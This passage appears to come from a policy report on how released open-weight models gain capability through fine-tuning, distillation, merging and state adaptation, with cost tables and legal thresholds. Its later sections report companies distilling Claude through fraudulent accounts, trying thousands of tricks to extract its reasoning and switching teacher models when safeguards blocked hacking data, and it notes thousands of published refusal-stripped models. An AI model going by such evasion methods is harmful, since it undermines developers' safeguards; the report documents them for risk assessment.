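| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 | 73.1 |

In a year, models built on the same pretrained weights went from fixing well under half of the SWE-bench problems to almost three quarters, close to GPT-5's 74.9%. Scores on academic and professional knowledge rose by only a point after R1. The software scores call for some caution because the agent programs differed and OpenAI has since found signs that leading models could recall some of the published fixes.

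DeepSeek's own comparison rules out continued pretraining as the source of the gains in the last step, from V3.1 to V3.2. In that step, DeepSeek trained the model on about 946 billion more tokens, or 6% of the original amount, to reduce the computation needed for long inputs by having the model use 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. With post-training unchanged, the resulting model scored about the same as before. Llemma 34B doubled its MATH score with a twentieth as many tokens, so token count alone is a poor guide to what a training run adds.

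The gains came from post-training, on which DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. It used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models from the V3.2 base in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. Because the specialists were built from the same weights DeepSeek was trying to improve, it didn't have to wait for a stronger model to appear.

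DeepSeek also generated practice tasks automatically, building 1,827 artificial environments in which agents had to plan trips or solve similar problems. It kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

A variant called V3.2-Speciale was trained only on reasoning, with less pressure to be brief. In DeepSeek's own test, it scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also reached gold-medal level on that year's informatics olympiad without being trained specifically for it.

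DeepSeek had advantages that a downloader lacks, above all the original training data, which makes it easier to continue pretraining without the model forgetting what it has learned. An outsider with the same hardware would probably gain less from continued pretraining. But most of the later gain came from post-training, which didn't require the original data. Cursor, for example, improved Kimi even though another company, Moonshot, had developed it.

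### State-linked groups

Governments could match these budgets, but the published cases are far smaller. In November 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a version of Meta's Llama 13B that Chinese researchers had adapted for military question answering and intelligence work and described in a paper that June. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They used about 100,000 military dialogue records. If each record ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 100 million tokens, or a five-thousandth of what Meta used to make Code Llama 7B.

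The researchers claimed that ChatBIT had about 90% of GPT-4's ability but did not explain how they had measured it. Relative scores like this can overstate a small model's ability, as Guanaco's did in 2023. The researchers also did not say whether anyone had deployed ChatBIT. Meta replied that any PLA use of its models was unauthorized and broke its usage policy, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant given China's own spending on AI. Meta's first point illustrates how little a licence can do to prevent unauthorized use once the weights are public.

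In the same report, Reuters said researchers at a Chinese state aviation company had written about using Llama 2 to develop electronic-warfare strategies. In October 2025, Reuters reviewed Chinese military patents, papers and purchasing records and found that DeepSeek's models had become the usual choice. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the records existed.

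American contractors also adapt open models. Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 adapted for national security users, in the same month as the ChatBIT report.

Research papers and purchasing notices are evidence of what researchers have trained and what military units want, but they don't establish that soldiers use these systems or that the systems work. The reports include no independent test of ChatBIT or the Norinco vehicle. They support the modest claim that state-linked groups adapt open weights when they can get them. They provide almost no evidence of what a state could achieve with a budget like DeepSeek's, and a state that had spent that much would have good reason not to publish the results.

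### Why a developer's own test understates this

The best-resourced groups can train a model on a subject it barely covers, follow that with post-training at a scale once limited to the original developer, and repair any damage they cause. Safety tests rarely include all three steps. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used 305 million tokens, while Llemma 34B's training used more than 160 times as many. Extending gpt-oss-120b's original training by 25%, as Code Llama did with its base model, would take roughly 500,000 processor-hours, which few developers would devote to a test before release.

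Several of these teams stopped training while their models were still improving, so a smaller test could underestimate the gains. Code Llama's predictions were still getting better after 500 billion tokens. NVIDIA's coding scores kept rising as it increased the number of training examples from 25,000 to 736,000. It trained Super on only one pass through the data because it lacked time and computing power, although small trials suggested that three or four passes would help. DeepSeek also expects further reinforcement learning to bring more gains.

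Testing each training stage separately also misses some of the gain. Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after fine-tuning also earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning. A developer that applied only reinforcement learning to its released weights would miss any gain that continued pretraining could have added.

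Cursor's results offer a partial remedy. During Composer 2's continued pretraining, prediction error fell in a regular way as training increased, so a developer could do several small training runs and extrapolate the trend to a larger one. This would work best for gradual gains and could miss sudden ones like ControlNet's.

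## What it costs to improve released weights, and who can do it

NVIDIA and Prime Intellect each used more than 500 processors to build derivatives of other companies' models. But most people who modify a released model have one graphics processor, or rent a few for a few hours. Their first obstacle is memory, because ordinary fine-tuning needs several times as much as running the model. Two methods, LoRA in 2021 and QLoRA in 2023, removed most of that extra memory requirement.

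### Training under one percent of the weights

A language model's weights sit mostly in large grids of numbers called matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every number in them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left each matrix *W* fixed and trained only two thin matrices, whose product they added to it:

new matrix = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. *W* holds *d*² weights and the two thin matrices together hold 2*dr*, so LoRA trains a share of 2*r*/*d*. For *d* = 4,096, the width of LLaMA 7B, and *r* = 16:

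*d*² = 16,777,216; 2*dr* = 131,072; share = 0.78%.

*A* picks out *r* patterns in the input, and *B* turns each one into a change in the output. An add-on of rank 16 can therefore make only 16 independent kinds of correction in each matrix. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model rarely requires a higher rank, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, as it does with ControlNet.

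LoRA saves memory because the software stores only the value of each frozen weight. For each weight it trains, the software usually also stores a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust the weight, and two running averages of past gradients. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and, at rank 4, shrank the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB. Training time fell by only about a quarter because every token still has to pass through the whole model.

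On GLUE, a set of short reading tasks, RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with LoRA and 88.9 with full fine-tuning. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, cites research finding that LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as its small add-on has room for the information in the dataset. The datasets used in continued pretraining, where a model learns a new field from billions of tokens, usually contain more information than the add-on can hold.

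### Four bits per weight

LoRA still keeps the whole original model in memory. *QLoRA* stores that frozen model at 4 bits per weight instead of 16. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the sums are:

- ordinary fine-tuning: 65 billion × 12 bytes = 780 GB
- frozen weights at 16 bits: 65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 GB
- frozen weights at 4 bits: 65 billion × ½ byte = 32.5 GB

Of the 12 bytes, two hold the weight, two hold its gradient and eight hold the running averages. QLoRA reduced the total to less than 48 GB, including the add-on and working memory, so the job fits on one professional graphics card instead of ten 80 GB processors.

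Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the choice of values matters. A network's weights cluster around zero in a bell curve, and QLoRA spaces its 16 values so that roughly equal numbers of weights are rounded to each. It also gives every block of 64 weights its own scaling factor. Compressing these scaling factors saves another 3 GB for a model of this size. During training, the software unpacks each matrix to 16 bits for each calculation that uses it, and changes only the add-on.

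The results matched those of 16-bit fine-tuning only when the team attached LoRA add-ons to every layer. The standard practice at the time was to attach them to two kinds of matrix, which did not match 16-bit results on large models. An evaluator who tests a model with LoRA's old default settings may therefore underestimate what fine-tuning can do.

*FinLoRA* (2024) gives similar figures for newer models. Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B at 4 bits took about 43 GB of GPU memory. The 8B version took about 8 GB at 4 bits, against 31 GB at 16 bits, so a good gaming card is enough to fine-tune it at 4 bits.

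### What the published prices leave out

The table below lists what projects reported paying, or how long they ran their processors if they gave no price. TinyZero is a small reinforcement-learning project from Berkeley, described in Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*. The price for DeepScaleR, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, comes from its developers, Luo, Tan and colleagues. Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines, fine-tunes open models for a fee per token. It opened to everyone on 12 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and its 2026 prices are in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

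| Date | Project | Reported cost | What that covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Alpaca, 7B | under $600 | Teacher's answers (under $500) and one training run (under $100) | Labour, later runs |
| March 2023 | Vicuna, 7B and 13B | $140 and $300 | Training on cheap, interruptible machines | Labour, and the ChatGPT conversations that users had shared |
| May 2023 | Guanaco, 65B (QLoRA) | 24 hours on one processor | The final fine-tuning | Over 1,000 other models trained for the study |
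| January 2025 | s1, 32B | 26 minutes on 16 processors | The final fine-tuning | 59,000 teacher solutions, grading, trial datasets |
| January 2025 | TinyZero, 3B | $30 | Reinforcement learning on one number game | Any wider skill |
| February 2025 | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | $4,500 | 3,800 processor-hours on 40,000 mathematics problems | Labour |
| 2026 | Tinker, Qwen3-8B | $22 | LoRA training on 50 million tokens | Data, labour, failed runs |
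| 2026 | Tinker, Kimi-K3.1-Pro | $1,600 | The same, on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters | The same |

Alpaca's $600 cost excludes labor. The project took the Stanford group less than two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). Taori and colleagues also note that OpenAI's terms forbade using its model's answers to develop competing models. A careful company would obey those terms, but a criminal would not. Vicuna's price depended on using machines that the cloud provider could reclaim at any moment. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the two runs at about $500 and $1,000 at ordinary rates.

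The s1 figure, about seven processor-hours, is the most misleading in the table because it leaves out the work of choosing the training examples. Before that run, Muennighoff and colleagues had two Qwen models attempt roughly 50,000 questions and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark the attempts, to help select 1,000 examples. Simpler ways of picking the 1,000, including picking at random, gave AIME 2024 scores around 30% lower on average.

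But the finished set of 1,000 examples is free to download, so the next team pays for only seven hours. In most of these projects, later teams likewise pay for one run and avoid the cost of the failed attempts, which fell on whoever found the recipe. The published prices are decent estimates of what it costs to copy a known recipe, but they are very little guide to the cost of inventing one.

TinyZero's $30 paid for training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The result shows that a small model can learn to check its work for very little money, but not that general reasoning costs $30. DeepScaleR covered competition mathematics and cost 150 times as much, even though its developers economised. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* reports that they ran the first phase on 8 processors and moved to 32 when they let the model write longer answers. *Reinforcement Learning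 for Reasoning in Small LLMs* reports a cheaper run, using at most 96 processor-hours, that raised a model's score on a school mathematics contest from 63% to 80%. That run started from DeepSeek's 1.5B derivative, so its cost excludes the more expensive training that DeepSeek had already paid for.

Repeating DeepSeek's distillation, which used 4.3 billion tokens of training data, would cost more than anything in the table. At Tinker's list prices, generating that much text with GLM-5.3, a large open reasoning model, would cost about $52,000. Training Qwen3.8-27B on it would cost about $18,000 per pass, so three passes would bring the total to roughly $105,000, not counting rejected solutions and trial runs. A start-up could easily afford that, and so could some criminal groups.

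The price of a training token has fallen less than one might expect since 2023, and the largest improvement has been in the models being trained. One pass through Vicuna's 370 million tokens would cost $163 for Qwen3-8B on Tinker, slightly more than the Vicuna team paid in 2023 to train a model of similar size. Huynh estimates that training an 8B model on a rented processor costs $0.09 per million tokens, or about $33 for the same pass, but he writes for Beam, which rents out processors. He also reports that Tinker raised its prices in July 2026 by about 10% for training and 50% for generating text, citing rising computing costs.

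### Merging

Merging, in its simplest form an average of several derivatives' weights, requires no training at all. If derivative *i* has weights *W* + Δ*ᵢ*, the average of *n* of them is

*W* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₙ*) / *n*.

Averaging *n* derivatives of the same base model keeps the base weights and adds each team's changes at 1/*n* of their strength. The derivatives need a common base because the weights at the same position in two models trained separately from scratch are unrelated, and averaging them produces noise. Averaging two derivatives of an 8B model takes about 16 billion simple arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in less time than it needs to read the files.

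LoRA add-ons combine in the same way, as the speed and style add-ons for Stable Diffusion did. The user has to add the products, *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂, because adding the factors first and then multiplying would introduce two terms that nobody trained, *B*₁*A*₂ and *B*₂*A*₁. Hu and colleagues point out that a user can also subtract an add-on to recover the original weights. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that mix add-ons to help a model generalise across tasks.

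The high scores of merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are weak evidence of ability. A merged model inherits any benchmark contamination from its parent models. Each merge is also nearly free, so a hobbyist can try hundreds and upload the one that scores highest by chance. Ten derivatives allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, even before anyone varies the proportions.

That number also complicates testing a model before release. A framework by Tse and colleagues, from the research group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, includes merging among the changes that a worst-case test should cover. A developer can try merging derivatives it has made itself, but not those that other people will upload after the release.

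### One skilled group serves everyone below it

Fine-tuning also takes much less skill than it used to. Huynh cites a tutorial whose author fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 7,244 examples in about three hours for roughly $25, including failed runs. Tinker runs the machines for its users, a job that once required a specialist for the largest models.

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might use a released model into four tiers:

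- Ordinary users run models as they find them and don't change the weights.
- Skilled developers have a single machine and use public tools for LoRA and model editing.
- Professional teams can fine-tune all of a model's weights and build agent programs around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

A skilled developer could afford most of the projects in the cost table. A professional team could repeat DeepSeek's distillation, but training on the scale of Code Llama or DeepSeek-V3.2 requires a well-resourced actor.

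The framework's central point is that the tiers interact. An ordinary user doesn't need to learn fine-tuning, because a professional team can fine-tune the model once and publish the result. If a derivative costs $100,000 to make and 10,000 people download it, the training cost is $10 per person, and the people who download it don't have to pay it.

Published derivatives change how to read the budget *B* in *C*(*W*, *T*, *B*), the best performance that someone with that budget can get from the weights by date *T*. A person with no money can download a derivative, so their best performance rises to that of the strongest published one they can run. A release committee worried about a lone amateur still has to consider what the richest group willing to publish could make.

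(Willing is an important word here. A state that trained a model for sabotage would keep it, and companies often keep their best derivatives too. But a company has every reason to publish a better general programmer, and an attacker can use that as well.)

Models with their refusals removed have already spread this way. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them in spring 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

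### Models too large for a home machine

The leading open models have grown faster than the memory of home computers. Running a model, or training a LoRA add-on for it, requires holding all its weights in memory, which takes half a gigabyte per billion parameters at 4 bits per weight. The table applies this rule to five models on Tinker's list. The processor counts assume 80 GB of memory each and cover only the weights, so real set-ups need more.

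| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Processors needed | Tinker's price per million training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1 | $4.10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | 1 | $0.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 | $14.58 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | $32.00 |

(The prices for the last two include a longer context window, which costs extra.)

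The three largest of these models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces computation. Kimi-K3.1-Pro uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, and gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion, so gpt-oss-120b costs less to train than a 27B model that uses all of its weights. The design doesn't reduce the memory required, because the next token may use different weights.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That's right for people who want to own the hardware, but hosted training weakens the argument, since anyone whom Thinking Machines accepts as a customer can train an add-on for Kimi-K3.1-Pro for $1,600. They still have to run the result somewhere, and three rented machines with eight processors each would cost about $750 a day at the $1.30 an hour that Huynh quotes for an older 80 GB processor.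 A determined group can pay that for a week, but few hobbyists would.

Almost anyone can afford to fine-tune a model of up to about 120 billion parameters with LoRA. Reinforcement learning gets expensive at smaller model sizes, because the model has to generate every answer before it can learn from it. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 answers each, as in DeepScaleR's first phase, would cost about $3,200 on Tinker for Qwen3-8B and $175,000 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, assuming 3,000 tokens per answer.

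Continued pretraining is expensive even for mid-sized models. At DeepScaleR's rate of about $1.18 per processor-hour, the 47,000 hours behind Llemma 34B would cost $56,000. Only companies and states can do it for the largest models. At 12 bytes per weight, changing all of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's weights would take 33.6 TB of memory, or 420 processors with 80 GB each, not counting the memory needed to process the training text. Everyone else has to wait until someone uses a model of that size to train a smaller one.

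## How much of a later gain belongs to the released weights

When someone uses a very large model to train a smaller, older one, four things contribute to the jump in the older model's scores: the old weights, the new teacher, the training data and the training method. DeepSeek's derivative of Qwen2.5-32B needed all four. Without R1 there would have been no traces to copy, and the poor results on Qwen1.5 suggest that traces help much less when a model's pretraining is weaker.

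How much of a gain comes from the weights rather than the recipe affects how much blame the developer deserves. If a recipe makes almost any model of a given size good at hacking, withholding one set of weights would have changed little. But if it works on only one family of models, that family's developer supplied something the attacker couldn't have found elsewhere.

Whether a gain depends on the base model also matters for forecasting. If a recipe adds about the same amount to every base model, a developer can measure the gain on someone else's model and expect the same for its own. Otherwise, the developer has to run the recipe on its own weights.

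The source of a later gain matters little to people facing the derivative model. If the model breaks into a hospital's network, the damage is the same whether the skill came from pretraining in 2024 or from a teacher model in 2026. The release margin likewise has to cover the whole rise in what the old weights can do, whatever its source.

### A two-by-two test

This example applies both an old recipe and a new recipe to an old base and a new base. A recipe is the teacher, data and method together. The scores are invented.

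| | Old recipe | New recipe | Added by the new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| New base | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| Added by the new base | 10 | 25 | |

Changing both the base and the recipe adds 55 points. If people change the recipe first, the new recipe adds 30 points and the new base then adds 25. If they change the base first, the new base adds 10 and the new recipe then adds 45. Both ways of dividing the gain are correct, because 15 of the points appear only when the new base and the new recipe are used together.

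A common way to settle the matter is to average over the two orders:

- recipe: (30 + 45) / 2 = 37.5
- base: (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5

Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. They always add up to the total, which is 55 here. But splitting the 15 shared points evenly is a convention, and an uneven split would fit the same four scores just as well.

The top row shows how much the old release improved after it came out. Its weights went from 20 to 50, a gain of 30 points. The 75 belongs to a later release, so an evaluator who saw only the old model at 20 and the newest one at 75 would overestimate the old release's growth by 25 points.

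Separating the effects of the teacher, the data and the method would take eight combinations, even with only two versions of each. Published work rarely tests four of these combinations.

### Experiments that fill the table

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) does cover four. It tested LLaMA and Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning on the same mixture of instructions, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. The last two columns show the results of applying the averaging rule to its scores.

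| Size and test | LLaMA, before → after | Llama 2, before → after | Recipe's share (points) | Base's share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MMLU | 31.5 → 44.8 | 41.8 → 49.2 | 10.35 | 7.35 |
| 13B, MMLU | 42.3 → 49.3 | 52.0 → 52.3 | 3.65 | 6.35 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 10.0 → 25.0 | 12.0 → 37.0 | 20.0 | 7.0 |
| 13B, GSM8K | 14.5 → 40.5 | 25.0 → 53.0 | 27.0 | 11.5 |

These models are obsolete, but their results show that one base model can gain more than another from fine-tuning on one test and less on a different test. On MMLU, a test of exam knowledge, the gains from fine-tuning and better pretraining overlapped. Fine-tuning added seven points to the 13B LLaMA's score but almost nothing to the 13B Llama 2's, which had already risen by more than seven points through better pretraining. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, better pretraining made fine-tuning more effective, and the 7B Llama 2 gained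 ten points more than LLaMA did from the same data.

Starting from a raw base model overstates the recipe's share of the gain here. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also notes that the reasoning examples in the mixture include GSM8K's own training questions.

They then compared that mixture with a newer one, using Llama 2 for both. The newer data raised the 7B model's average over eight tests from 47.8 to 54.2, but the 70B model's only from 71.5 to 72.4. About two thirds of the 7B gain came from one test of how often a model produces toxic text. Without that test, the newer data added about 2.5 points to the 7B average. Replacing LLaMA 7B with Llama 2 7B while keeping the older data had added 7.4 points on a similar set of tests.

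Ivison and colleagues had switched to Llama 2 by then, so they didn't report how the newer data would have affected LLaMA. That is the one combination of base model and data that someone judging the LLaMA release would want to see tested.

The training set of 817 worked solutions that Ye and colleagues tried on two generations of Qwen leaves a different gap. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B went from 16.5% to 57.1%, and Qwen1.5-32B reached 10.0% from a starting score they don't report. Call that score *x*. Then

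- recipe: (40.6 + 10.0 − *x*) / 2
- base: (47.1 + 16.5 − *x*) / 2

If the training didn't make Qwen1.5 worse, *x* lies between 0 and 10, and the base earns about 56% of the total at either end of that range. (Both starting models had already had Alibaba's instruction training, so "base" includes that as well.)

*How2Everything* (2026) made a finer comparison of base models by applying the same recipe to successive pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, on tasks that ask for step-by-step procedures. It found that the recipe produced gains only when the checkpoint was far enough into pretraining.

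The size of a gain is a poor guide to the quality of the weights, because weaker models can gain more on narrower tasks. *LoRA Land* (2024) fine-tuned ten base models on 31 tasks and found average gains of between 26.3 and 51.2 points, depending on the base. Gemma-2b gained the most but still scored lowest after fine-tuning. A weak model has more room to improve on a task that mainly requires a fixed form of answer, while long reasoning seems to need material that only good pretraining supplies.

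Other experiments keep the base model fixed and change the training data. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Mistral 7B on four published datasets for working with tables. On a set of mathematics questions about tables, the model scored 66.9% before this training, and the four trained versions scored between 62.2% and 75.0%. Deng and colleagues also trained three base models of the same size on one of the datasets, and the results on that dataset's own test ranged from 19.3 for OLMo to 27.8 for Phi 3. Earlier papers had each used a different base with different data, so a reader couldn't have told whether the base or the data was responsible for the results.

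Ye and colleagues also separated the effect of the data from that of the teacher. They used R1 to write every solution and kept Qwen2.5-32B as the base model, but replaced 500 easy problems with 500 from past AIME exams. They report that this change alone improved accuracy on AIME 2024 by 16%, to 51.5%.

The training method can matter as much as the data. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), LoRA recovered most of the benefit of full fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell far short of it for the 3B model on the same data. With full fine-tuning, the 3B model trained on good data roughly matched the 7B model trained on other data. An evaluator who had tried only LoRA on the 3B model would have wrongly attributed the shortfall to the weights instead of the method.

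### When the teacher is a closed model

Some of the new base models in such comparisons owe part of their ability to other companies' models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on them (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

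Anthropic has since reported larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot. It says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then saved the text as fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three named in February had responded by the time it published, and Alibaba did not answer a request from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research institute head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who pointed out that distillation is common across the industry and called the accusation an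 attempt to "kick away the ladder". (Anthropic has since accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from resellers.) Other critics can point to Anthropic's own record. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusation alongside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

Neither reply addresses whether the copying took place. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. But the figures are Anthropic's own, and Semafor notes that the company has consistently favoured export restrictions that would slow its Chinese competitors.

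Counts of exchanges also don't measure how much the models gained. Only Alibaba could measure that, by comparing a Qwen model trained with the Claude transcripts to an otherwise identical one trained without them. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to leading American models with far less computing power, and the public evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

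Anthropic says in its September report that, in its own research, distilling a frontier model could help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the transcripts contained little on those subjects. This bears directly on release decisions, but Anthropic gives no scores. The earlier distillation results make it more plausible that a student would gain reasoning ability this way than facts it lacked.

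Safeguards on teacher models have some effect. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, tried to collect hacking solutions from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3. When safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which its staff thought less well protected. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

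Blocking most exchanges with a teacher model may not keep old models from improving, because improving one takes few examples. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of Alibaba's exchanges, about 1.5 million would still have got through, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its derivatives. Not every exchange makes a useful example, but s1 needed only 1,000. An old model can also learn from an open teacher such as QwQ-32B.

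Better guards would probably slow the newest open models most, since few open teachers are stronger than they are. Older models would be affected later and less directly, because the open teachers available to them would improve more slowly.

### Who answers for a derivative

Lawmakers can't run a two-by-two test on every derivative, so they have divided responsibility by computing power and cost.

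California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from the models and from derivatives that other people made. Someone who modified such a model would have taken on a developer's duties only if they fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a rule based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

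California enacted SB 53 a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but it doesn't revive the duty to guard against harm from other people's derivatives.

The European Union drew a similar line. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Those duties, such as documenting the new training data, cover only the modification. The Commission called the threshold indicative and expected few modifications to reach it at the time.

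The European guidelines' threshold of one third is close to SB 1047's ratio, since 3 × 10²⁵ is 30% of 10²⁶. SB 1047 would have left the original developer answerable for a derivative made with less compute than its threshold. Under the European guidelines, the original provider keeps its duties for the model it released, but whoever makes a derivative below the threshold takes on none of a model provider's duties.

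Most of the large gains described so far came from training that used less compute than that threshold. Three passes through DeepSeek's distillation data come to about 13 billion tokens, while Alibaba reported pretraining Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion. DeepSeek's training therefore used about 0.07% of the original compute, and it raised the 32B model's AIME 2024 score by 46 points. Including the compute R1 used to write the examples would barely change that share. Llemma and most sizes of Code Llama were also below the threshold. Only the largest Code Llama, at 50%, would have exceeded it if someone other than Meta had trained it.

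Some improvements need no further training. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports that the weight changes from post-training one version of a model can carry over to another version. The transfer only requires adding and subtracting weights, so it takes negligible computing however much the second version improves.

A compute threshold is still a reasonable way to exempt people who couldn't meet a provider's duties, such as a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes. Anyone can also calculate before training whether they will cross it. A capability threshold would cover a dangerous derivative made with little compute, but only if every modifier tested for dangerous skills, and most have neither the expertise nor a reason to suspect a problem. Regulators could catch some of these derivatives by requiring tests only from people who publish models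 trained for hacking or biology, however little compute they used. That rule would miss private derivatives and any general reasoning model that turned out to be good at both.

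## Converting post-release gains into training compute

A legal compute threshold measures how much compute someone used to make a derivative model, which reveals little about how much capability the model gained. Compute can also measure the gain itself, as the extra pretraining the original model would have needed to score as well as the derivative.

A release decision needs a common unit for capability gains because points on different tests aren't comparable. DeepSeek's distillation raised Qwen2.5-32B by 46 points on AIME 2024 and by 13 on GPQA Diamond, but a developer can't use either figure to judge how far the model has moved towards a dangerous level on a third test. Training compute is the obvious candidate, because larger training runs have raised scores on most tests fairly consistently for years.

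### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an enhancement in four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute *C*, and record its score *p*₀.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute, and record its score *p*₁.
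3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p*₁.
4. Divide the two: CEG = *C*′ / *C*.

The third step is the hardest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they searched other people's papers for cases where a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and some solved examples in its prompt beat the plain 175-billion version on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio of their training compute equals the ratio of their sizes, which is about 26, and the CEG is above that.

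Where no such pair existed, they interpolated. In one case, a second model, called a verifier, picked the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Training the verifier on human marks for every step, rather than only on final answers, added about 8 points to the score. A model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute of a smaller one scored 20 points higher. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, the step-by-step marking was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

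They sorted the methods into five classes: tools, prompting, scaffolding (the agent programs described earlier), choosing among several solutions, and better training data. The table gives examples of each, and its last column shows the cost of producing an answer as a multiple of the original cost.

| Method | Class | Where it helped | CEG | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
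|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Facts, arithmetic, dates | above 20 | 0.1% | 1× |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | SuperGLUE | above 26 | none | 5–50× |
| Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | Prompting | Several reasoning tests | above 9 | none | 10× |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | HumanEval | above 10 | none | 80× |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Solution choice | GSM8K | above 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
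| Orca, trained on a teacher's explanations | Data | A range of tests | about 10 | 2.5% | 1× |
| Minerva, trained on cleaned scientific papers | Data | Harder mathematics | above 67 | 10% | 1× |
| InstructGPT | Data | Following instructions | above 3,900 | 0.31% | 1× |

Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers now build most of these methods into new models before release, so the table shows how much a cheap method could once add but gives very little indication of how much remains to be added.

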